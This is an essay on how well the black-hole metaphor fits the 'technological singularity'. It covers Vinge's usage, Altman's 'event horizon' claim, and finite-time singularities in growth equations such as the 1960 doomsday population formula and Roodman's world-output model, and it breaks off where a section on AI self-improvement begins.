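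Whether a singularity indicates a breakdown of general relativity may depend on how "singularity" is defined. In a 2024 conference abstract published in DPG-Verhandlungen, the proceedings of the German Physical Society, Kiril Maltsev argues that a prediction of infinite curvature indicates a breakdown, but a prediction of incomplete paths does not. If he is right, Penrose's theorem alone is no evidence that the theory fails, because it proves only that some paths are incomplete.

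Surveys suggest that belief in a literal singularity is a minority position. Chen and colleagues asked participants at a 2024 conference on black holes in Copenhagen what happens to infalling matter. Of the 77 whose answers counted, 29% said that it is crushed into a singularity, and a combined 38% said that it bounces out into our universe, bounces into another one, or becomes a "fuzzball", an object from string theory. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) analyses a larger online survey by the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine*, in which 40.5% of the 1,675 respondents chose the singularity. Anyone could answer the online survey, and the conference sample was small, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for physicists in general. Still, a singularity was the most popular specific answer in both groups.

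## How far the comparison with a black hole holds

In 1998, after other writers pressed him on the word "singularity", Vernor Vinge explained that he had taken from general relativity the idea of a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. He also wanted the word to convey a wall, or prediction horizon, that nobody can see past. A black hole has a counterpart to each idea, but in different places. General relativity probably fails very close to r = 0. The boundary that hides the interior is the event horizon at r = R, which a person falling into one of the largest known holes would cross three days before reaching that region. Much of the trouble with the comparison comes from using one word for both ideas, and the rest comes from features of black holes that Vinge never meant to borrow.

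### Infinity

Vinge did not mean that anything would become infinite. Peter McCluskey, a commentator, complained in 1998 that the word's mathematical overtones led people with apocalyptic leanings to expect a sudden leap, when an S-shaped curve was more realistic. Vinge agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford remarked that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that such terms always exist. For example, without friction, the textbook formula for how far a swing travels when pushed in a steady rhythm has a pole, where the answer is infinite, at the swing's natural frequency. Every real swing has some friction, which makes the answer finite.

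Walsh's first "quibble" in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) is also that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one. He notes that many proponents argue only for exponential growth. An exponential curve has a finite value at every date, and no point on it differs in kind from any other.

A few authors do mean infinite intelligence. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong one as machine intelligence approaching infinity in a finite time. The argument for the strong definition is that people disagree about how much intelligence would count, and growth to infinity passes every level anyone might choose. But this definition excludes any machine whose intelligence stays finite, even one that became a trillion times as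 capable as people before levelling off, so probably nothing could meet it.

Physicists usually define a singular spacetime by a path that stops after a finite length, so infinity is not essential to the physics either. This feature carries over even less well, because a traveller on such a path has no "afterwards", whereas nearly everyone who writes about the technological singularity goes on to discuss the world after it. When Ulam wrote that human affairs could not continue, he meant in their familiar form, so his phrase is not as close to the physics as it sounds. Human extinction would end humanity, but the rest of the world would continue.

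### Which theory fails

General relativity is a single theory, and physicists can use its equations to estimate where it stops being reliable. The "old models" that Vinge expected people to discard might include Moore's law, economists' accounts of growth, a diplomat's sense of how governments behave and a builder's estimate of how long a bridge takes. No set of equations connects these models, so nobody can calculate the level of machine intelligence at which they would fail, and they need not fail together. A wage forecast might be useless within a year of superintelligence, while tide tables might stay accurate for centuries.

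Many of these models share an assumption, usually unstated, that people are the most capable minds around. Superintelligence would make that assumption false, and the models would then fail much as Newton's mechanics does at high speed. For a particle at 99% of the speed of light, Newton's formula gives a kinetic energy about twelve times too small, and nothing in the formula indicates the error. Similarly, a model of the labour market that assumed only people could do skilled work would continue to give finite, plausible and wrong answers. General relativity fails differently at r = 0, where the theory's own quantities grow without limit. The closest parallel to that failure is a growth equation that reaches infinity at a finite date, because it also breaks down by its own mathematics.

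Vinge's 1998 explanation also does not require the future to be unknowable, because a more complicated model may succeed where a simple one fails. Engineers can treat air as a continuous fluid near the ground, but at the edge of space the molecules are too far apart, so engineers simulate collisions between them instead. Physicists hope that a quantum theory of gravity will similarly succeed near r = 0. If the technological singularity is a failure of this kind, people need better models, though whether those would also fail to predict superhuman minds is a separate question.

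In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Eden (2016) writes that quantities such as density become infinite, "or rather meaningless", at the centre of a black hole, and that IQ would likewise become meaningless for minds far beyond ours. He is right about IQ, because an IQ score converts a person's rank among other people into a number, and a mind that outperformed everybody would have no rank to convert. But other measures, such as how long a task a system can complete or how many open problems it solves, continue past the human level. IQ would therefore fail in the way Schwarzschild's coordinates fail at r = R, where the infinity disappears once physicists choose better coordinates.

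### Fixed points and receding horizons

Whether a spacetime contains an incomplete path does not depend on the observer, although what happens to a traveller can depend on how she moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes spacetimes in which tidal forces tear one traveller apart, while another, who speeds up and slows down in just the right way, gets as close as she likes to the same limit unharmed. The incomplete path exists for both. A black hole's event horizon does not depend on the observer either. *Black holes and black hole thermodynamics without event horizons* (2008) points out that the horizon's definition refers to signals reaching infinity, not to specific observers.

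In the 1998 discussion, Alexander Chislenko proposed replacing the singularity with a "Concept Horizon", which does depend on the observer. He preferred this term because it also implies many possible points of entry and "an ever-elusive position". He thought the singularity had already arrived for most people, since they had no useful model of where civilisation was heading. Another participant, Michael Lorrey, argued that people see further into the future as their own abilities grow, so nobody ever reaches the singularity.

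An example shows how far this is from Vinge's wall. Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster can say something useful about the next 25 years, so her prediction horizon is 2045. If she can always forecast 25 years ahead, the horizon will have moved to 2055 by 2030, and she will never reach it. If her range shrinks to 15 years by 2030 and to 5 years by 2040, the horizon stays at 2045 and she will reach it. If her range shrinks more slowly, to 20 years by 2030, the horizon will have moved to 2050, which is half a year later for each year that passes.

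Vinge's wall can exist only if foresight shrinks by a full year every year and different forecasters run out of it at about the same date. Chislenko's horizon requires neither condition. His kind of singularity cannot have a date, so anyone who accepts it should find "the singularity will arrive in 2045" incomplete rather than wrong, because it leaves out whose horizon is meant.

Physics has horizons of this sort too. If a rocket accelerated at 1 g forever through empty, flat spacetime, light from events more than about a light year behind it would never catch up. This horizon moves with the rocket and vanishes if the crew switch off the engine. It resembles Chislenko's horizon more than a black hole's does, although it lies behind the traveller. Curiel reports that some physicists define even a black hole's horizon relative to a set of observers and what they are investigating, much as "equilibrium"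 in thermodynamics makes sense only relative to a timescale.

### Which way the barrier faces

An event horizon lets signals in but not out, so a person who crosses it learns what is inside, while someone who stays outside never finds out what happened to her. A future event is hidden only from people who live before it, and everyone who lives through it finds out what happens. Nobody can stay outside and watch forever, because everyone moves into the future together.

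Benford described a possible exception, in which a small part of humanity takes off "beyond view" and most people stay behind as outsiders of a kind. But the small group could still send messages back, even if no one left behind could understand them, whereas an event horizon stops any signal from getting out.

The barrier between the present and a technological singularity is also not special, because no signal from any future date, even next Tuesday, reaches today. People know about the future by predicting it, so their knowledge extends only as far as their predictions do. An event horizon does not stop prediction. Without observing the interior of a Schwarzschild black hole, physicists can use general relativity to calculate how long a falling person has left and how strongly the tidal force stretches her at each radius.

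The two cases are therefore nearly opposite. Physicists who stay outside a black hole can predict most of its interior, though they can never observe it. If Vinge is right, people who live before a technological singularity cannot predict what follows, but they may well live to see it.

### Altman's event horizon

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post from June 2025, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The image seems apt in one respect, because a person who falls into a large black hole notices nothing when crossing the horizon. People still died of disease and no robots walked the streets when Altman wrote, and he remarked that the approach of superintelligence was "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

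But it is hard to announce a crossing that nobody can notice. Whether someone is inside an event horizon depends on everything that happens later. Visser (2017) writes in *From mindless mathematics to thinking meat?* that to find out, one would have to wait until "the trump of doom" and then work backwards.

Altman's evidence all concerned the present and recent past. AI systems were already smarter than people in many ways, hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT, and some scientists reported being two or three times as productive as before. All of this could be true even if progress later stalled. To know that there was no way back, he would have had to know that no war, treaty, chip shortage or technical dead end would ever stop the process. His later remarks are also hard to reconcile with the image of an event horizon. In December 2026 he wanted limits on how intelligent models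 become relative to people. Somebody past an event horizon cannot choose to stop short of r = 0, so either those limits would be futile or the horizon was still ahead.

Physicists disagree about whether an event horizon is worth defining when it is so hard to locate. Carlo Rovelli thinks the standard definition is "probably very useless", because nobody can compute the future of a real black hole. *Singularities, black holes, and cosmic censorship* (2021) quotes him but argues that an event horizon can be a real object, and that mathematicians can prove theorems about it, even if people cannot compute where it is. On that view, Altman's sentence might be true, though he couldn't have known it.

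Altman could have made a weaker claim. An apparent horizon is, roughly, a surface from which even outward-moving light fails to spread at that moment. Visser (2014), in *Physical observability of horizons*, argues that observers in a limited region can detect apparent horizons but generally cannot detect event horizons. The counterpart for AI would be a present measurement, perhaps one showing that each round of AI-assisted research was speeding up the next without extra human effort. Altman came close to this when he wrote that existing tools would help to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". His statement that "the takeoff has started" is probably best read this way. Such a measurement would not establish a point of no return, and neither does an apparent horizon. Curiel warns that something that enters one might get out again, depending on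 how the surface evolves.

Readers took the sentence in both senses. Fortune (2025) explained the event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, explains it as a point of no return, which he says comes when a system can improve itself autonomously. Klainerman, a mathematician who works on the stability of black holes, doubts that AI has reached that point. He cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own software and tests the changes. It can become better at making further changes, but its designers chose the goals and the tests. His objection doesn't apply to Fortune's reading, because self-improvement can begin under human direction. Even fully autonomous self-improvement would not be a point of no return if people could still switch the system off.

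Later passages in the essay also conflict with its opening. Altman describes progress as an exponential that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is "one smooth curve". Such a curve looks the same from every point on it, so no point could serve as a horizon. Near the end he writes that "most of the path in front of us is now lit", although a reader who took the horizon image seriously would expect darkness.

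### Singularity and horizon exchanged

In a 1983 column, which Klainerman quotes, Vinge compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole and called both "impenetrable". The event horizon hides the centre of a black hole. A "naked" singularity, which has no horizon around it, could be visible. The unknowability Vinge described therefore corresponds to the horizon rather than the singularity. He partly conceded this in September 1998, when he agreed that a person who became greater than human would "more properly" regard the singularity as a horizon.

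Popular accounts also substitute the event horizon for the singularity. Eden derives the term from gravitational singularities, then explains it by the event horizon, past which outsiders cannot see, and ends by calling the emergence of superintelligence an event horizon. After Altman wrote that people were past the event horizon, McKay's article was headlined *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*. Someone who has just crossed a black hole's event horizon, however, has not yet reached the singularity.

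By that standard, two of Altman's statements fit together fairly well, because they put the event horizon before the singularity. He placed himself past the event horizon in June 2025 and "on the eve of the singularity" in December 2026. His July 2026 statement that people were "in the singularity" has no counterpart in general relativity, where a path ends at the singularity and nobody is ever in it. Elon Musk made similar statements. Klainerman quotes him as writing in February 2025 that "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", and *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Musk as writing in July 2026 that "We are in the Singularity".

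Confusing a horizon with a singularity matters because someone falling into a large black hole would feel nothing on crossing the horizon but could not miss the tidal forces near the singularity, at r = 0. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Kurzweil's singularity, an unmistakable break, with Altman's, which begins while daily life still seems normal, and observes that its arrival may be hard to recognise. In this respect, Kurzweil's version resembles a black hole's singularity and Altman's resembles its horizon. Someone who uses "singularity" for both can treat an alarming year as proof that it has arrived, and still say that an uneventful year is consistent with its arrival.

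### Other names

In 1998 McCluskey hoped that it was not too late to rename the idea, and suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension". Vinge liked "transcendence" because nobody would take it to mean that something becomes infinite, though he thought its greatest weakness might be its association with religious transformations. The name suits Bostrom's Superintelligence, which is about minds that rise above ours, and implies nothing about speed or predictability. But it makes the event sound like an improvement, and Vinge noted that his singularity did not rule out the destruction of humanity.

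The novelist David Brin wrote of a "phase shift" in the same exchange. "Phase change", as when water freezes, is perhaps the best of the physical alternatives. A phase change is also a singularity in the mathematical sense. Free energy, which determines whether ice or liquid water is stable, has a corner at the freezing point when plotted against temperature, like the V in the graph of the absolute value of x. Nothing becomes infinite, but a description that worked on one side fails on the other. Visser adds that such a corner is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system, though in a glass of water the rounding is far too small to notice.

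The weakness of "phase change" is that nobody has identified a quantity in AI that corresponds to temperature, let alone its critical value, whereas physicists know the temperature at which water freezes and what ice is like. The name also implies a sharp change. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and the emergence of superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier increases in complexity. His view is therefore compatible with the term "transcendence" but not with "phase change".

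The horizon seen at sea suits Chislenko's idea. It is about 5 km away for someone standing on the beach and 36 km away for someone on top of a 100-metre cliff. It recedes as one approaches, and nothing unusual happens there. Vinge objected that "horizon" recalled past technological changes, which people had been flexible enough to absorb, and implied that the person who arrives is the same one who set out. He compared the change to the growth of an embryo into a child, which nobody would naturally describe as passing a horizon. Both objections concern the size of the change, which a name for the limit of foresight doesn't have to convey. Hanson saw no sharp horizon, only a view that fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual".

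The best defence of "singularity" is that a metaphor needs to carry over only one feature. A computer virus deserves its name because it copies itself using its host's machinery, even though it has no proteins and causes no fever. Vinge can likewise say that the technological singularity shares one feature with a black hole, which is that a model that worked well elsewhere fails there. If he claims only this, none of the mismatches proves him wrong.

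The defence works, but black holes are not the only case in which a model breaks down. Newton's mechanics fails at high speed, and the fluid model of air fails at the edge of space. Comparison with a black hole also suggests infinity, darkness and the impossibility of escape. Vinge rejected the idea of infinity, the darkness belongs to a black hole's horizon rather than its singularity, and nobody has shown that a technological singularity would be inescapable. People do draw false conclusions from the black hole comparison, as McCluskey complained, whereas hardly anyone draws false conclusions about computers from the biology of viruses. Phrases such as "past the event horizon" make this mistake more likely.

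Some writers now use the word without the metaphor. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, defines the singularity as a period in which major breakthroughs follow one another extremely quickly and transform the human condition on a timescale that matters to an individual life. He treats it as part of a long acceleration that began with biological evolution. This definition doesn't require anything to become infinite, hidden or irreversible, so readers can understand it without knowing about black holes.

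## Growth that would reach infinity on a fixed date

When the solution of a growth equation becomes infinite at a finite date, the word "singularity" is literal and needs no comparison with black holes. Anyone can calculate the date of such a finite-time singularity from the equation and the starting value, but the calculation doesn't show whether anything in the world grows this way. Researchers have fitted equations of this kind to the human population and the world economy. The population formula gave a date in November 2026, which has now passed.

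### One equation, three outcomes

Let A be the size of something that grows, such as a population, an economy or a stock of knowledge, and suppose that its speed of growth depends only on its size:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here dA/dt is the amount A gains per unit of time, k is a positive constant, and r sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. Doubling A raises the speed of growth by a factor of 2^r. To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^r and integrate from the start, when A = A₀. For every r except 1, the result is:

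A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) + (1−r)kt

If r is between 0 and 1, A keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. If r is 1, the solution is the exponential A = A₀e^(kt), which grows by the same percentage every year and so doubles at fixed intervals.

If r is greater than 1, then 1 − r is negative, and the right-hand side shrinks steadily until it reaches zero at

T = A₀^(1−r)/(k(r−1))

The left-hand side is now 1/A^(r−1), which approaches zero only as A grows without limit, so A goes to infinity at T. This is called hyperbolic growth. For example, if A₀ = 1, k = 0.5 and r = 1.5, then T = 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4 and the solution is A = 16/(4 − t)². The table compares this solution with two that have the same A₀ and k but a smaller r.

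| t | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 3.99 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 8 | 9 | 55 | none |

In the last column, the first doubling takes 1.17 units of time, the second 0.83 and the third 0.59. Each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so the times of infinitely many doublings add up to exactly 4 units. A therefore has a pole at T = 4. The formula gives finite values again after t = 4, but they mean nothing here because A would have to grow through infinity to reach them, which is impossible.

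*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) quotes a joke by the economist Robert Solow about the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Solow said that claiming a quantity will eventually pass any bound is quite different from claiming it will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas."

### A test for any growth equation

The speed of growth need not be a power of A. If dA/dt = f(A), where f is any function that stays positive, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from A₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

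T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

A becomes infinite only if the integral converges, meaning that it has a finite value, and that value is the date when this happens. For f(A) = kA^r with r above 1, the integral gives the same T as before.

When dA/dt is proportional to a power of A, growth faster than every exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Other super-exponential growth may not, as Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* with the equation dA/dt = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm. The percentage growth rate is log A, which eventually exceeds any fixed rate, so the growth is super-exponential. But the time A takes to grow is ∫ dA/(A log A). Substituting u = log A turns this into ∫ du/u, which equals log u and grows without limit as u does, so A does not reach infinity at any finite date.

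The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), an exponential of an exponential. Starting from 2, A is about 168 at t = 2 and 1.1 million at t = 3. At t = 10 it has 6,631 digits, but it remains finite then and at every later date. With slightly stronger feedback, dA/dt = A(log A)², the integral converges, and A goes from 2 to infinity at about t = 1.44.

Rising growth rates therefore do not prove that there will be a finite-time singularity. Ord describes a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the quantity would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. The integral also runs to infinity, so its value depends on how growth behaves at sizes nobody has observed. Measurements cannot establish that a singularity lies ahead without an independent reason to think that the same equation holds beyond the data.

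### The missing knee

An exponential has no date T, although a chart of one often seems to show a special moment, the "knee", where a nearly flat line turns sharply upward. The knee's position depends on the chart's scale. Suppose something has size 1 in year 0 and doubles every year. On a chart whose vertical axis runs to 1,000, the line stays close to the bottom until about year 6 and leaves the top in year 10. If the axis runs to a million, the line stays close to the bottom until about year 16, so the knee appears ten years later even though the quantity is the same.

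This happens because 2^(t+10) = 1,024 × 2^t, so waiting ten years only multiplies the labels on the vertical axis by 1,024. Any two stretches of an exponential that cover the same length of time are scaled copies of each other. On an axis that spaces 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 equally, the exponential becomes a straight line, as Roodman notes, and the knee disappears.

These changes do not affect the date of a finite-time singularity. Counting people in millions instead of one by one alters A₀ and k, but the effects cancel in the formula for T. On the equally spaced axis, a hyperbolic curve still bends upward and becomes vertical at T.

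Kurzweil extends long-run curves and calls the result a singularity, but his date of 2045 doesn't appear to be a T. According to Ord, in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil preferred dA/dt = kA log A to equations with powers above 1 because it keeps A finite at every date. He thought long-run data already showed this doubly exponential growth. He also found it hard to explain how people could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

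Kurzweil cannot have got 2045 from the shape of his curves, because neither an exponential nor a double exponential has a special date. It must be the year when a curve crosses a level he considers decisive, and someone else could choose a different level. If capability doubled every year, setting the level a thousand times higher would delay the singularity by about ten years. A chosen level can still be important, as the legal age of adulthood is, even though people don't change abruptly when they turn eighteen. But the case for 2045 depends on why that level matters, as well as on whether the curves continue.

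### The doomsday equation of 1960

The best-known attempt to find a real T is *Doomsday*, a short 1960 paper in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who worked in the department of electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. In the usual population model, crowding slows growth, and numbers level off in an S-shaped curve. This model works reasonably well for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. *Doomsday* suggests that people are different because they can communicate. A larger population can form a better coalition against nature, which makes its members safer and better fed, so the growth rate rises with the population.

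To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population, dating from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed to have been copied from one another. The best fit was:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. In the general equation, r is just over 2. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, and the margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way. Since the exponent is almost 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and it doubles in about half the time left. The next doubling would have taken about 34 years in 1960, with 67 years to go, and about five months at the end of 2025.

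"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" playfully applies its formula to the past. By its calculation, Charlemagne, with the population figures he could have had, would have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, the formula gives a lone "Adam" some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper also teases people who feared famine, arguing that technology had always kept pace with population, so their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

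The exact day was a joke too. According to a *New York Times* report, reprinted in part in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), von Foerster looked for a suitable date near the middle of the range and found a Friday the thirteenth. It was also his birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed out to *Newsweek*'s Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the science did not support such precision. With its margin of error, the fit gave a date between mid-2021 and mid-2032.

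Demographers criticized the forecast. One objection was that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. This is a good reason to reject the infinity, but the formula did not require such a fast doubling until 2025. Another critic, the public health expert Harold Dorn, predicted that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time. He was wrong. According to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), the forecast did better in the 1960s and 1970s than conventional ones, which repeatedly came out too low.

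The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with the actual population, rounded.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | about 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | just over 6 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | just under 8 billion |
| 2026 | 205 billion | about 8.3 billion |

Accounts differ on when the formula stopped closely matching the world's population. TechSpot says the late 1970s, while Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, says the 1990s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993. A 2010 conference abstract by Willms, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts the 1994 population slightly above the formula's prediction.

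The disagreement matters less once growth rates are considered separately from totals. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left. In 1968 that was 1.7% a year, while actual growth peaked at 2.1%, according to Roodman. By 1994 the formula required 3% a year, higher than growth had ever been, and actual growth had been slowing for a quarter of a century. The totals still agreed in 1994 because the population had earlier run ahead of the formula, which was now catching up. Comparing only totals would therefore have made the formula look accurate just before it failed badly.

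About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026, a figure that DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, links to United Nations data. The forecast had a margin of 5.5 years, so the date passing without incident would not by itself have refuted it. But even with doomsday moved to the end of that range, in 2032, and the rest of the formula unchanged, the formula gives about 33 billion people for November 2026, about four times the actual number.

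The main reason is that people had fewer children. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, reports that women had five children on average in 1960 and have 2.2 now, and that yearly births per thousand people have fallen from 32 to 16. The population took 48 years to grow from 2 billion to 4 billion and another 48 to reach 8 billion in 2022, so by then the doubling time had stopped shrinking.

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for the possibility that people might choose smaller families. The equation does leave this out, but the paper addresses it at the end by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population. Von Foerster and colleagues thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to set up, and calculated that it would have to halve the birth rate and bring the average family to just over two children. The world's birth rate and average family size have since fallen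 to almost exactly those levels.

### Two readings of the failure

In October 2026, as the date approached, *Science* published an assessment by the economist Javier Birchenall. In a passage quoted by Slashdot, he treats the equation's failure as a cautionary tale about "the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". TechSpot, which links to his article, adds that the connection between a larger population and faster growth began to weaken in the mid-1960s. The economist Michael Kremer found such a connection in 1993, using population estimates going back a million years. Adding United Nations figures up to 2023 weakens it, because the recent years, though few, have by far the largest populations. The early estimates are also doubtful, since they rely on sparse archaeological evidence and on assumptions about how many people the land could support.

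Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that Birchenall had missed the joke. According to Rocha, who knew von Foerster and had discussed the paper with him, von Foerster meant the absurd result to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that can regulate itself, and that people should curb population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

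The paper supports Rocha up to a point. It proposes a peoplo-stat, which would be pointless if infinity were inevitable, and its stated aim is to fuel the debate about population control. But it also claims to predict doomsday to within about ten years and expresses "considerable confidence" that technology will keep up for at least three more generations. The paper seems to present the infinity as a joke but the curve fairly seriously. Birchenall and Rocha agree that the equation described the past well but could not describe people who changed their behaviour.

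### What resistance does to an infinity

Benford's remark that a simple resistive term makes any singularity non-singular applies directly to these equations. Take the earlier example, which became infinite at t = 4, and subtract a small term for resistance:

dA/dt = 0.5A^1.5 − 0.005A²

At the start, when A = 1, resistance takes away only 1% of the growth. But the resistance term, A², increases faster than the growth term, A^1.5, and the two balance at A = 10,000, where growth stops. At t = 3, A is about 14, compared with 16 without resistance. At t = 4, it is about 760 instead of infinite. A grows fastest at t = 4.17 and has almost reached 10,000 by t = 4.5.

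With resistance, A no longer becomes infinite, but it still rises by a factor of about 700 between t = 3 and t = 4.5, and the old T is still a fairly good guide to when this happens. With a tenth of the resistance, the ceiling would be a million. Most people who use hyperbolic models expect something like this. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes a quantity such as intelligence will become infinite, and argues that a hyperbola can be a good model if it fits over a large range of sizes before it fails.

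Benford's "any" is too strong, because resistance prevents infinity only if it rises faster with A than the growth does. If the term subtracted is 0.05A instead of 0.005A², it takes away 10% of the growth at the start but a shrinking share as A rises, and A still becomes infinite, at t = 4.21 instead of t = 4. In practice this may not matter much, since a finite planet should eventually provide resistance that rises fast enough. But nobody can say where the ceiling is without identifying that resistance. Willms fits S-shaped alternatives to the population data and obtains a maximum population for the planet. These curves have five adjustable constants, which makes a good fit easier to get, so that maximum deserves less confidence than the fit might suggest.

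Growth can also shoot up and then collapse, as output did in Roodman's simulation of an economy that used up natural resources faster than sunlight could renew them. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom he quotes, say that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". World population went through such a change, but it began in the mid-1960s, about sixty years before the calculated date. On this evidence, an equation must fail by T and may fail long before then.

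Another of the 1998 commentators, Chislenko, suspected that the choice of curve was part of the problem. People first watched population, he wrote, which for a time obeyed the hyperbolic "law". When that slowed, they plotted energy consumption, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. He thought it natural that people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because it is the most exciting trend of the moment. All of history then looks like a preparation for it. To illustrate this kind of extrapolation, he recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

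A standard S-shaped curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling, so a quantity that attracts attention because it is rising fast may have only one doubling left. A fast-rising curve is therefore weaker evidence of continued growth when people chose it because it was rising fast, though this doesn't show that any particular curve is about to level off.

### World output since 10,000 BCE

Roodman's own study used world economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He chose output over population because he considers it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. That is sensible, although Chislenko might have noted that population growth had already slowed by then and output growth had slowed less. The series starts at $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people living on $400 each, and ends at $73.6 trillion. The early figures are partly guesswork.

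An exponential curve fits the data poorly, because output doubled faster as it grew. Roodman then plotted output against the number of years remaining until 2047, with equal spacing for each factor of ten on both axes. The points lie close to a straight line, which is characteristic of hyperbolic growth. Extended forward, the line reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, and it has no finite value for 2047.

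Roodman added random shocks to the equation to allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, then simulated 10,000 alternative histories. Starting from the actual output in 2019, the chance of never reaching infinity was 1 in 10⁶⁹, although he had hoped that infinity would be possible but not inevitable. The median date for reaching it was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. These odds assume that the equation is right and don't include the chance that it is wrong. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of his, gives a less exotic result from the same model, a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. By comparison, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4% a year.

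The equation fits the data well, and Roodman shows that it is also a special case of standard economic models, provided that people can invest in technology as they invest in factories. He imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. If investment doubles the labour, capital and skills, output doubles. If it also doubles the technology, everything else becomes twice as productive, so output quadruples. The economy then has four units to invest, which raises every input from two units to six and multiplies output by nine, to 36. Solow avoided this runaway growth by assuming that technology improves at a steady rate whatever the economy does. That assumption produces steady growth, but it does not explain where new technology comes from.

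Roodman also tested how well the model would have predicted each period from the data before it. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in more than 90% of the simulations, so the model underestimated the Industrial Revolution. The last four data points, all since 1990, were low compared with the simulations. Growth has recently been slower and steadier than the model predicts, and Roodman cannot tell whether this is permanent or a pause of a century or so. Earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. He does not expect infinite output in 2047 or at any other time, partly because inventions take time to spread, but he thinks another economic explosion is possible and that AI is its most plausible cause.

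One possible explanation for the slowdown comes from the population data. In the models that his colleague finds most plausible, new ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth needs more and more people. Growth can accelerate if extra output leads to extra people, who then have extra ideas. This happened for most of history, because until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence and a larger harvest meant a larger population. Now people in richer countries tend to have fewer children, so extra output no longer leads to extra people. The feedback loop might return if extra output could buy more AI researchers in place of human ones.

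## Whether AI that improves AI could grow that way

AI could restore the feedback loop from output to researchers, because a company can run more copies of an AI researcher as soon as it has the computing power. Whether this would cause a finite-time singularity depends on how quickly research gets harder and how long each round of improvement takes. Economists mostly model the difficulty of research, but in August 2026 the Oxford researcher Toby Ord argued that the length of the rounds matters more, at least for whether growth would become infinite by a particular date or only be steep for a while.

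### How copied researchers raise the exponent

Most of the recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only 1.5 times as fast if λ is 0.6, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β, which is positive, measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by 24%.

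Growth therefore slows down if the number of researchers is fixed. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to a growing population. AI changes this because better software also supplies more labour. If AI does all the research, L equals the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency A, and the equation becomes:

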